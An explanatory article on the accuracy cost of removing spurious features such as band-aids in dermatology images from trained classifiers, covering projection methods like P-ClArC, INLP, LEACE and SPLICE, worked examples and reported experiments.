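# The accuracy cost of removing spurious features from trained models

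## What is removed from a trained model, and what can be lost with it

An image classifier trained on labelled examples learns whatever features help it predict the label. Some are features its designers intended it to use, such as the colour and outline of a mole. Others are incidental, such as the camera, the hospital or an object next to the mole. Engineers who find incidental features in a trained model often try to remove them, and doing so often lowers the model's accuracy. This drop can have several different causes.

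The standard example comes from dermatology, where researchers train classifiers to separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones using diagnosed photographs published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 of these images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, showed a colourful patch or band-aid on the skin. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to use the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, which would be dangerous for any patient with a band-aid next to a melanoma. Researchers still test new correction methods on this case, for instance in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026).

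The lesion's appearance is a core feature here, meaning a property of the input that determines the correct label and should drive the prediction. The band-aid is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but that the model should not rely on. It is also an artifact, a spurious feature that is a visible or recordable by-product of how the data were made, like a ruler or a watermark. Not every spurious feature is an artifact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, train one classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs where gender correlates with hair colour. Gender is a spurious feature in that task, but it is not a by-product of how the photographs were made.

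Rieger and colleagues trained a second network without any of the images that showed band-aid patches. On test images without patches, it reached an AUC of 0.88 (the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a random benign one), against 0.87 for the network trained on everything, so removal did not reduce performance there. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) took networks already trained on a larger ISIC collection and suppressed the internal traces of three artifacts, including band-aids. Accuracy on images that contained no artifact fell by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the network. The two experiments differ in data, networks and measure, so their figures can't be compared directly. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that leaving band-aid images out of training and suppressing band-aid traces in a trained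 network are different operations with different effects on performance.

### Finding the artifact inside the network

A network of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and passes them on. Cutting the chain after any layer splits it into a feature extractor, which produces the activations at the cut, and a head, which turns them into a prediction. If the layer at the cut has m units, the extractor turns each image into a vector a with m entries, a point in an m-dimensional space. Bareeva and colleagues cut after the last convolutional layer. Delzer and Bender tune the position of the cut, since different concepts show up most clearly at different depths.

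Adding a band-aid to a photograph moves its point in this space. The artifact direction is the direction of that movement, and one estimates it from examples: a set of images with the artifact, a set without it, and the activations of both. The older recipe, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 under the name concept activation vector, fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets and takes its weight vector as the direction. This has a weakness. A classifier's weights serve to separate the sets as well as possible, and Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that unrelated variation in the data can pull them away from the direction in which the artifact actually shifts the activations. The newer recipe, the pattern concept activation vector, is

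v ∝ cov(a, q) / var(q),

where q is 1 for an image with the artifact and 0 for one without. For a yes-or-no label like this one, the formula works out to the mean activation with the artifact minus the mean activation without it.

The band-aid images and the clean images should come from the same class. If every band-aid image is benign and the clean images are a mixture, the difference between the means includes some of the difference between benign and malignant, and deleting it removes some of the information used for diagnosis.

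Even a careful estimate of an artifact's direction can be poor. Bareeva and colleagues pasted artifacts onto clean images, recorded how each image's activations shifted, and compared the shifts with the estimated direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the band-aid in the network ResNet18, the pattern estimate scored 0.41 on average when they computed it from the pasted pairs, but only 0.17 when they computed it from ordinary images in the dataset. The scores are probably below 1 partly because a band-aid shifts different images in different ways, so no single direction could match them all. Still, 0.17 is low, and deleting that direction removes something only loosely related to band-aids.

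### Projection and pruning

With a direction v of length 1 in hand, the usual edit is a projection. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced it as projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. It replaces each activation a by

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where z is the mean activation of artifact-free examples. The product vᵀ(a − z) is a single number, the distance from z to a as measured along v. The formula subtracts exactly that much of v. Afterwards every image has the same value along v, namely the value of the average artifact-free image, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

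An example with two units shows the side effect. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 2), so the reference value along v is 2.2. An image with a band-aid is at (5, 5) and has the value 7 along v. The projection moves it to (2.12, 1.16), which has the value 2.2, as intended. Another image, without a band-aid, is at (4, 2). Its value along v is 4 for reasons unrelated to band-aids, but the projection moves it too, to (2.92, 0.56).

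Whether the move matters depends on the head. Suppose the head is linear and computes a score wᵀa + b. The projection then changes the score by

−(wᵀv) · vᵀ(a − z).

The first factor is the head's weight on the artifact direction v, and the second is how far this image lies from the reference along v. If either is zero, the prediction does not change. Anders and colleagues assume that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v, which they call a strong assumption. Under that assumption, artifact-free images have no spread along v, so the edit barely changes them.

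The other common edit is unit pruning, which sets the activation of the single unit that responds to the artifact to zero, or to its mean over some reference images, for every input. This is also a projection, because, as Pahde and colleagues note, a single neuron corresponds to a direction vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Choosing between zero and the mean is then a choice of z. Zero is the cruder option because a normally active unit never outputs zero on typical inputs, so the head receives activations unlike those it was trained on. Pruning doesn't require estimating a direction, but it does require a unit that responds to the artifact and little else, and many units respond to several unrelated things.

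### Editing, refitting and training anew

Papers on this subject use "removal" for three procedures, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Editing with a frozen head takes the least compute. It inserts the projection after the chosen layer and leaves all the weights unchanged, so it needs no training. Anders and colleagues proposed this method as P-ClArC, and Bareeva and colleagues used it in the experiment above. However, the head was trained while the shortcut was available, so it may put less weight on the core features than it could.

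One can also retrain the head, meaning the later layers, on the edited activations. Delzer and Bender warn that the earlier layers must stay frozen, or the network may learn to represent the artifact along a new direction that the projection does not remove. A related method, augmentative ClArC, depends on refitting. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the projective version, which suppresses the artifact at test time. The augmentative version adds the artifact to the activations of all samples during fine-tuning, so that its presence stops being informative and the head becomes less sensitive to it. Deep feature reweighting, which often appears in the same comparisons, refits the last layer on data in which artifact and label are no longer correlated, without deleting any direction.

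The third procedure is to train a new model without the feature. Rieger and colleagues did this by leaving out the patch images, nearly ten thousand photographs in their data. Anders and colleagues object to this kind of deletion because the discarded images often contain other things worth learning. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* instead covers each patch with skin from elsewhere. In tabular or synthetic data, one can withhold a column. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, compare a "full model", which receives the core features and the spurious one, with a "core model", which receives only the core features. Their core model is trained from scratch, so its errors can't be used to predict how a projection would affect a network that has already been trained.

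### Where lost accuracy can come from

Khani and Liang found two explanations in earlier work for the loss of accuracy and added a third. A fourth explanation concerns the test rather than the model.

- The core features alone may not suffice, because they are so noisy or incomplete that even the best possible model would predict better with the spurious feature than without it.
- The removal may corrupt core features, since the deleted direction or unit also carried part of them.
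- The learner's preference among equally good fits may change: where the training data allow many solutions, a learner that lacks one feature settles on a different solution, and that one may do worse on new inputs.
- The test score may have been inflated, because the test images repeated the accidental correlation of the training images and so gave credit for the shortcut.

Bareeva and colleagues call the second kind of loss "collateral damage", meaning accuracy lost because the removal also altered or deleted core features. The fourth kind is the loss of accuracy that came from the shortcut, which doesn't matter to anyone who wants to use the model on data where the shortcut doesn't hold.

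The removal procedure limits which of these causes are possible. If the head is frozen, nothing is relearned, so a changed preference among fits cannot be the cause. Training a new model without one input column leaves the core features intact, which rules out corruption. Painting over a band-aid in an image can still corrupt core features, since artifacts sometimes overlap the lesion. An inflated test score is possible with any of the three procedures.

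### Which accuracy fell

A clean sample is an input that does not contain the artifact. An ideal correction would not change the model's predictions on clean samples, so accuracy on them is a natural measure of unintended damage. This accuracy doesn't show which kinds of samples are affected, however, so researchers divide the data into groups of samples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Two labels and an artifact that is present or absent make four groups. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest of them.

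Average group accuracy and worst group accuracy can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. In one of the designs that Delzer and Bender use for their training and validation data, the spurious feature points to the right label in two groups, which each hold 49 per cent of the images, and to the wrong label in two others, which each hold 1 per cent. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would score 98 per cent on data with these proportions, but its average group accuracy would be 50 per cent and its worst group accuracy zero. Replacing it with a classifier that uses only core features and is right 90 per cent of the time in every group would lower ordinary accuracy by eight points but raise the other two measures to 90 per cent. Delzer and Bender therefore report the group measures, and for most of their datasets they build test sets with equally large groups.

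*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) divides the ISIC images into three groups: non-cancerous with a patch, non-cancerous without one, and cancerous. Standard networks lose accuracy on the non-cancerous images without a patch, which lack the expected sign of a benign lesion. The dataset has no images of cancerous lesions with a patch, so a test set drawn from it cannot measure accuracy on them, although these are the cases in which the shortcut could delay a patient's diagnosis. Bareeva and colleagues address a similar gap for another artifact, bright reflections, by superimposing them on every image in a separate test set.

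Even groups that are present in the data may be tiny. Delzer and Bender include a medical dataset of 1,507 ovarian follicles, in which follicle size is the spurious feature and only 117 images show follicles that are growing but still small. The test set is a tenth of the data, so it has only about a dozen of these images, and one more mistake lowers the group's accuracy by roughly eight percentage points.

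## How overlap between the artifact direction and class directions harms clean samples

The score-change formula from the previous section shows when a projection harms clean samples. With a frozen linear head that has weights w and bias b, the score changes by

−(wᵀv) · vᵀ(a − z).

A sample's margin is the absolute value of its original score. A clean sample changes class when the projection moves its score towards zero by more than this margin. This requires enough overlap between the artifact direction v and the class direction, and enough distance along v between the sample and the reference point z. Clean samples can lie away from z because they are spread out along v, or because their whole class is offset from z.

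With more than two classes, the same condition applies to each pair, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A head with several layers is not linear, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extends the argument to neural networks because they are piecewise linear. The formula is then exact only for edits that stay within one linear piece.

The same paper rewrites the edited model as a new linear classifier with weights w − (wᵀv)v and bias b + (wᵀv)(vᵀz). So v determines how far the decision boundary tilts, while z only shifts it, and either can be wrong even if the other is correct.

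### A two-dimensional example

The following example is derived from the formula and does not come from a published paper. Let the clean samples of two equally large classes centre on +m·u and −m·u, where u is a unit vector. The head has weights w = u and bias b = 0, so the class averages score +m and −m. The artifact direction v makes an angle φ with u, and c = cos φ.

If z is the midpoint between the classes, then z = 0. The class averages have components of +mc and −mc along v, and the projection removes these components. This shrinks the averages' scores to ±m(1 − c²), or ±m·sin²φ. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 75 per cent of the margin, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves only 19 per cent. The class averages stay on the right side of the boundary, but samples that were already close to it may cross it.

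If z is the average of the positive class, so z = m·u, that average doesn't move and the whole loss falls on the negative class. The negative class's average score goes from −m to −m(1 − 2c²), which crosses zero once the cosine c exceeds 0.71.

To turn margins into accuracies, suppose the samples are normally distributed around their class averages, with a standard deviation of m/2 in every direction. Before the edit, the head then classifies 98 per cent of them correctly.

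| Cosine between u and v | Margin left in both classes, z midway | Accuracy, z midway | Margin left in the negative class, z at the positive average | Accuracy, z at the positive average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 97% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 96% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 92% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 81% | −62% | 50% |

Accuracy falls more slowly than the margin because the projection also narrows the scatter of the scores. With z midway, even a cosine of 0.5 lowers accuracy by only two points. With z at the positive average and a cosine of 0.9, the model labels almost everything positive and loses 48 points. Only 17 of those come from information the projection deleted. The other 31 come from a misplaced boundary, and moving the decision threshold would recover them without changing the weights. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a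 study that reported only AUC would miss those 31 points.

The head in this example puts weight on v only because v overlaps with u. A head that has learned the shortcut puts extra weight on v, giving w = u + βv. If z is midway between the class averages, the extra weight doesn't change the remaining margin, because the projection removes it. If z is at the positive average, the extra weight enters the bias, and the head classifies the average of the negative class as positive when 2c² + βc exceeds 1. With β = 1, this happens above a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.71 when β = 0. A badly placed reference therefore does more harm in networks that rely heavily on the shortcut, which are the networks that most need correction.

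### Where to put the reference point

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* follows the usual method of taking the reference z from the clean samples of the class that contains the artifact, so that their scores stay the same. In the paper's logistic regression example, this leaves the boundary closer to that class than to the other. The paper also mentions using the average of all samples of that class, with and without the artifact. This moves the boundary back towards the middle but changes the scores of clean samples.

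Since v should come from images of a single class, reusing the same clean images for z is convenient, but the formula doesn't require it. One could instead estimate v within the artifact's class and take z from clean samples of all classes in equal numbers.

Bareeva and colleagues show in a small simulation that a reference of this kind can harm clean samples. Clean samples of class 1 centre on (0, 8, 0) and those of class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur only in class 1, and the samples with them centre on (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). If both artifact directions and the reference come from class 1, the projection moves the average of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7), which gives it the same second coordinate as class 1. Many class 2 samples then crossed the boundary of the frozen network. The classes were still far apart on the first axis, but the network had not learned to rely on that axis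 alone.

### Overlap in trained networks

Bareeva and colleagues measured the overlap in networks trained on three datasets. Two of the datasets use FunnyBirds, which generates computer-rendered birds from parts such as beaks and wings.

- The two-class set has 5,000 birds of each class. A third of the class 0 images contain a green box and carry the label of class 1. The birds in them still look like class 0, so the box is the only reason to answer class 1.
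- The ten-class set has 1,000 birds of each class. Half of the class 0 images contain between one and ten particular background objects. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in the beak, which makes the objects an attractive shortcut.
- ISIC2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. Band-aids go with ordinary moles, reflections with benign keratoses (harmless growths of the outer skin), and skin markers with both.

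The paper tests the assumption that clean samples have no spread along v by computing the values of 500 clean images along v in ResNet18. Clean birds of class 1 had notably high values for the green box, as did clean photographs with pale skin or white patches for the reflections. The paper notes that such features could matter for the diagnosis.

The two overlaps probably have different causes. Pale skin looks like a reflection. A green box looks nothing like a class 1 bird, but the network had to give both the same answer, and a late layer can do this by mapping images with a box to the same region as class 1 birds. If so, a shortcut will tend to overlap with a class direction because the network uses it, and better estimation would not remove the overlap. A mixture of classes cannot explain it either, because the authors computed the direction from pairs of images that differed only in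 the box. However, the box sometimes covers the beak, which makes a missing beak part of the measured change. The authors expect the large number of pairs to dilute this effect.

The largest overlaps they report are in EfficientNet-B0, trained on the ten-class set. Of the 100 cosines between the ten object directions and the average feature directions of the ten classes, the largest was 0.90, 16 were above 0.71 in absolute value, and 36 were above 0.5. Two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The overlap extended beyond the class that the shortcut pointed to. The objects occurred only with class 0, yet their cosines with class 0 ranged from −0.45 to 0.70, and the value of 0.90 belonged to class 2.

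A feature that is spurious for one class can also be a core feature of another. *From Hope to Safety* describes such a case in ImageNet, a large photo dataset, where the correction aimed to stop a network from using timestamps as evidence for the tench, a fish. Suppressing the timestamp direction for all inputs lowered accuracy on clean images of classes that depend on similar features, such as "digital clock". Delzer and Bender note that a single projection cannot treat the two classes differently. They add that overlap is a particular danger in small datasets, and that finding a layer with little overlap may take extensive tuning.

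### Does the one-sided reference explain the collapse of class 1?

After the projection, ResNet18 mistook class 1 birds for class 0. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the green box and class 1. The reference may also have contributed, because it came from clean images of class 0 birds only. The projection therefore gave every class 1 bird the typical class 0 value along v, as in the worked example where z was one class's average.

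The paper does not list which labels the corrected networks assigned, but they can be inferred from its accuracy and F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall, and the figures suggest that it is averaged over the classes. The percentages for the two-class test are consistent with 67 clean birds of class 0 and 100 of class 1. On these birds, ResNet18 has an accuracy of 40.1 per cent and an F1 of 28.6, the exact scores of a network that labels every bird class 0. VGG16 has 59.9 per cent and 37.5, the exact scores of a network that labels every bird class 1. The other entries in this table are inferred from the scores in the same way.

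| Test | Source of the reference images | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class birds | Class 0 | Labels all clean birds class 0 | Labels all clean birds class 1 | Mostly right; its errors fit class 0 birds labelled class 1 |
| Ten-class birds | Class 0 | Labels all clean birds class 0 | Labels nearly all clean birds class 0 | Gives all clean birds one label, not class 0 |
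| ISIC2019 | Classes in which the artifacts are common | Uses several labels | Uses several labels | Labels all clean images ordinary moles |

In six of these nine cases, the network gives all or nearly all images the same label, and in four of the six that label is a class that supplied the reference. This fits the one-sided explanation. The ISIC2019 case is the most worrying, since a network that labels every image an ordinary mole misses every melanoma.

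The other two collapses don't fit this explanation. The projection doesn't move z. If z is the average of the clean class 0 birds and the head is linear, their average score cannot change, so they cannot all move to the wrong side of the boundary, yet in VGG16 they apparently did. VGG16's multi-layer head could explain this, as could a difference between the reference images and the test images, but the paper investigates neither possibility. The one-sided reference therefore probably contributed to the collapse in ResNet18, but it can't be the whole explanation across networks. The paper doesn't repeat the experiment with z midway between the classes, which would show how much the one-sided reference contributes.

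The reconstruction also changes how to interpret the corrected ResNet18's perfect accuracy on birds with a green box. Those birds all belong to class 0, so a network that labels everything class 0 gets them right without having learned to ignore the box.

### Errors in the estimated direction

The estimate of v can also introduce overlap. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use "filter" for the older kind of estimate, a linear classifier's weight vector, and "pattern" for the newer kind, the difference between the two averages.

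A small example shows how far unrelated variation can turn a filter away from the artifact's direction. Suppose the artifact shifts activations along the first of two axes, while an unrelated feature varies at 45 degrees to it with a variance of 1, and noise adds a variance of 0.1 in every direction. A classifier separates samples with and without the artifact better if its weights tilt away from the unrelated variation. Pahde and colleagues derive the tilt that minimises this variation. Here, the best weights point about 40 degrees away from the artifact's true direction, but the difference between the two groups' averages still points along the first axis. Filters also depend on the units of measurement. Multiplying a coordinate by a thousand makes the artifact's shift in that coordinate a thousand times larger, but the filter's weight on it a thousand times smaller.

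Bareeva and colleagues compared both kinds of direction, filters and patterns, with the shifts that artifacts caused in individual images. For the green box in ResNet18, the average cosine was 0.101 for the filter and 0.824 for the pattern. Projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.101 leaves more than 99 per cent of the shift's length. At 0.824 it still leaves 57 per cent, so even a good pattern does not remove the artifact completely. Patterns had the higher cosine in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The three exceptions were all in EfficientNet-B0 with directions computed from ordinary dataset images, and two of those three patterns had cosines slightly below zero.

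A more faithful direction does not always preserve more accuracy on clean samples. Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction in a correction method that fine-tunes the network and penalises it for responding to movement along v. The sizes of the effects may not carry over to projection, which is a different method. In VGG16, trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, one common filter lowered clean accuracy from 78 to 69 per cent, while the pattern left it at 78. In ResNet18, trained on skin lesions with artificial timestamps, the pattern lowered clean accuracy from 84 to 76 per cent and the filter only to 82. But with a timestamp on every image, the pattern raised accuracy from 54 to 73 per cent and the filter only to 59. The filter seems to have reduced clean accuracy less partly because it corrected less.

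Patterns can mix features that often occur together, because the difference between the averages then contains both. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found this in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where beards and neckties both occur mostly in pictures of men. The estimated directions for the two were similar, and using the necktie direction to add a necktie to generated faces also added moustaches and glasses. The paper's remedy is to estimate all directions together, with a penalty for nonzero cosines between them. The penalty needs a moderate weight, because too strong a penalty yields directions that are perpendicular but no longer represent the features.

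They then tested whether the overlap causes damage. They trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair, with a timestamp on 40 per cent of the blond images and 0.5 per cent of the others. A white box appeared on 50 per cent of the images with a timestamp and 10 per cent of those without. They applied the same projection method to this network using either the ordinary pattern for the timestamp or the direction from their joint estimate. The ordinary pattern lowered accuracy on clean images significantly and helped only slightly on images with a timestamp, while the joint estimate did well on both kinds of images.

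Since only the direction changed, this is better evidence of cause and effect than cosines from a damaged network. However, the new direction also located the timestamp more precisely, so the reduced overlap may not be the only reason for the improvement. The evidence is also limited by how the paper defines the ordinary pattern, which compares all images that have the feature with all that lack it, whatever their class. Timestamps were eighty times as frequent on blond images as on others, so this pattern probably included a good deal of blond hair, which the network was supposed to recognise. Estimating the pattern within one class might have avoided much of the damage without any penalty.

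*ICON decomposition* (2026) argues more generally that remedies like this treat individual symptoms of a root problem, which is that methods that analyse one concept at a time cannot separate its contribution from those of correlated concepts. Some overlap may also be inherent in the features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of toxicity and sentiment, which are hard to vary independently because toxic text is usually negative.

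*OrthoEraser* (2026) removes harmful concepts from an image generator and measures the side effects with the Fréchet inception distance, where lower values mean that the images changed less. Directly suppressing the units involved gave 16.64, while editing only along directions perpendicular to the harmless features gave 1.15. The distance measures image quality rather than classification, but the result agrees with the CelebA experiment in that the edit does less harm when it avoids directions that other features use. Classifiers could benefit from a similar idea, oblique projection, which measures the artifact along one direction and subtracts it along another.

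### How well the cosine predicts damage

A cosine near zero between v and every class direction suggests that the projection will do little harm, but a large cosine is not enough to predict how much accuracy will be lost. The loss also depends on the head's weight on v, the size of the margins and the position of z. In the worked example, where the cosine is 0.71, accuracy falls by 6 points with one reference and 23 with the other.

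Deleting more artifact directions can also do more harm. If the deleted directions are perpendicular to one another, their squared cosines with a class direction add up. Ten such directions, each with a cosine of 0.3 with u, would remove 90 per cent of the margin with z midway. Bareeva and colleagues found that clean accuracy in VGG16 declined as they suppressed more of the ten background objects. The largest losses came in the ten-class set when all ten were suppressed at once, so the cosine of any single object understates the combined overlap.

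The published cosines come from only a few networks and are used to explain damage that had already been observed. No study seems to have fitted a relation between cosine and lost accuracy and then tested it on new networks. The two-class experiment suggests such a relation would be hard to find. All three networks had the same data and artifact, and their estimated box directions were about equally faithful, with cosines between 0.78 and 0.86. Yet two of the networks ended up predicting a single label for every sample, while EfficientNet-B0 lost only about eight points of accuracy.

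The damage to a particular network is easier to measure than to predict. Comparing the edited network with the original on clean validation images shows how accuracy changes in each class. If one class loses most of its accuracy while another gains, the reference point is the first thing to check, since changing z or the threshold requires no training. If accuracy falls in all classes and no threshold restores it, the frozen head has probably lost information it used, and only a different direction, layer or head can help.

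## How the choice of projection and refitting the head change the loss

Accuracy can fall after a projection because the projection deleted information the classifier needs or because the frozen head doesn't suit the edited activations. Refitting the head can fix the mismatch, but it can't restore deleted information. Most of the theory on this comes from work on text, where researchers usually aim to remove gender or race from a language model's activations. They call the feature they want to remove the "concept" and write x for the activations, y for the task label and z for the concept's label. The earlier formulas used z for the reference point, which here is the mean activation μ.

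### Linear guardedness

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls activations linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than always guessing its most common value. *LEACE* (2023) uses a slightly different definition that is easier to work with, which requires that for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently, when every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

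The proof relies on the fact that replacing each sample's score with the average score of its concept group cannot raise the expected value of a convex loss. If the groups have equal mean activations, a linear predictor gives them equal average scores, so it cannot do better than a constant. If the means differ, a predictor with a small weight along the difference has a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

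Let Σxz be the covariance between the activations and the concept. An edit that multiplies the activations by a matrix P changes this covariance to PΣxz, so linear guardedness requires

PΣxz = 0.

For a concept with two values, Σxz is a single vector along the pattern direction, so deleting one direction is enough. The pattern direction here is computed over the whole dataset rather than within one class.

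The guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept does not hold for every measure of performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUC when the means are equal, and the same is true of accuracy. Suppose half the samples have the concept and an activation of exactly 0. The other half lack it, and 90 per cent of them have an activation of −1 while the remaining 10 per cent have an activation of 9. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95 per cent of all samples correctly.

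Later layers can also use information that a linear predictor can't. *MANCE* (2026) notes that groups with equal means may still differ in variance, which a nonlinear classifier can detect. Methods that aim to hide the concept from nonlinear classifiers typically have to delete more. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) propose a method that looks for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. They found no number that suits every purpose, because keeping more dimensions preserves more of the concept as well as more of the other information.

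### From repeated projections to a single one

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to reach linear guardedness. INLP trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the concept, projects out the probe's weight vector, and repeats both steps on the projected data until no new probe does better than guessing. They tested it on word vectors that a linear classifier could separate perfectly into male-biased and female-biased words. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy had fallen to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent.

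Researchers using INLP concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry information about gender. The covariance condition suggests that most of INLP's deletions were unnecessary for linear guarding. Each round deletes the probe's filter, which generally differs from Σxz, so some of the difference between the means remains and the next probe detects it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP with a single projection along the difference between the means. The single projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

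An orthogonal projection along the difference between the means is still not the smallest edit that works. The condition PΣxz = 0 fixes what P must delete but leaves open where it moves the activations. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the P that changes the activations least on average. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · fᵀ(x − μ) / (fᵀd), where d = Σxz and f = Σxx⁻¹Σxz.

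Here Σxx is the covariance matrix of the activations, d is the pattern, and the filter f contains the weights of a linear regression that predicts the concept from the activations. LEACE measures the concept along the filter and subtracts it along the pattern, so it is an oblique projection. The two directions coincide after whitening, a linear transformation that gives every activation variance 1 and removes the correlations between them. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the concept direction from whitened activations is the same as LEACE.

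Removing a concept with k values requires deleting at most k − 1 dimensions. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left the tags partly predictable. But even exact LEACE can be destructive when the concept has many dimensions. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case where the concept is a vector whose covariance matrix with the activations is invertible. The only P that satisfies the condition is then zero, so LEACE deletes every dimension, however small the covariances are.

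### Preserving the covariance with the label

LEACE takes no account of the task, so the smallest edit may still remove much of what the head needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second condition. Their method, SPLICE, which the published version of the paper calls SPLINCE, looks for the smallest edit that satisfies both

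PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy.

The second equation keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. Both equations can hold only if the label direction Σxy does not lie within the deleted subspace. For a two-valued concept and label, this means Σxy must not be a multiple of Σxz.

The paper's Theorem 2 limits what this can achieve. Suppose one refits an unregularized linear head after the projection. Then all projections that delete the same subspace lead to the same predictions. The reason is that a head with weights w gives the edited activations the score

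wᵀPx = (Pᵀw)ᵀx,

so it acts on the original activations with weights Pᵀw. Whatever w is, these effective weights are perpendicular to the deleted subspace, and every vector perpendicular to it is available for some w. Two projections that delete the same subspace therefore offer the head the same set of possible predictors, and training picks the same best one, provided it is unique.

LEACE, SPLICE and an orthogonal projection along Σxz all delete the same subspace, so they reduce accuracy by the same amount when the head is refitted. INLP deletes other directions and can reduce accuracy more. The refitted head's bias also compensates for any constant shift, so a badly placed reference point no longer reduces accuracy.

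### A whitened example

In a two-dimensional example, the activations x₁ and x₂ are whitened and have mean zero. The concept direction Σxz points along (1, 0), so both methods have to delete x₁. The label direction Σxy points along (cos φ, sin φ).

LEACE leaves (0, x₂), and SPLICE leaves (x₂/tan φ, x₂). SPLICE restores the covariance with the label by copying a multiple of x₂ into the first position, but the copy adds no information. The table compares the two methods at φ = 30°, for normally distributed activations and a frozen head with weights (cos φ, sin φ).

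| | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited activations | (0, x₂) | (1.73x₂, x₂) |
| Total variance (2 before the edit) | 1 | 4 |
| Score from the frozen head | 0.5x₂ | 2x₂ |
| Samples with a score above 0 (50% before) | 50% | 50% |
| Samples with a score above 1 (16% before) | 2% | 31% |
| Label variance a refitted head explains, as a share of the original | 25% | 25% |

With a threshold of zero, both methods give the same decisions because their scores always have the same sign. With a threshold of 1, LEACE produces far too few positive predictions, and SPLICE produces nearly twice as many as it should. If the frozen head also gives a third activation x₃ a weight of 0.5, the score is 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ after LEACE and 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ after SPLICE, so their decisions can differ even with a threshold of zero. Which method is more accurate then depends on how well x₂ and x₃ predict the label.

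The methods differ in a similar way under regularization. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, shrinks the score more when the activations are small. With a penalty equal to the variance of one original activation, the refitted score shrinks to 50 per cent of its unpenalized size after LEACE, but only to 80 per cent after SPLICE. In this example, switching from LEACE to SPLICE has the same effect as dividing the penalty by four.

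Any edit that preserves the label direction exactly must cause this amplification. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a linear map that deletes one direction and preserves another must stretch some vectors by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This factor is 2 at 30 degrees and almost 10 at 6 degrees, and the map stretches noise along with signal. Preserved covariance is therefore a poor guide to preserved accuracy. In this example, SPLICE retains all the covariance, but the edited activations can explain only a quarter of the label variance that the original activations could.

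### Experiments with frozen and refitted heads

*LEACE* tests how well a classifier can predict profession from BERT's activations after gender is deleted from them. It uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies labelled with gender and profession. To measure bias, the paper calculates the gap between the shares of women and men in each profession whom the classifier correctly identifies, then takes the root mean square of these gaps over all professions.

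| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2 lost points, so a good part of the loss came from the mismatch with the old head. If regularization had little effect, Theorem 2 implies that no other projection with the same deleted subspace would recover the remaining 1.2 points through a refitted linear head. But refitting also nearly doubled the gender gap, which is possible because guardedness holds only over the dataset as a whole. As Ravfogel and colleagues note, a classifier may still be able to recover gender among nurses alone, and a refitted head can use such differences.

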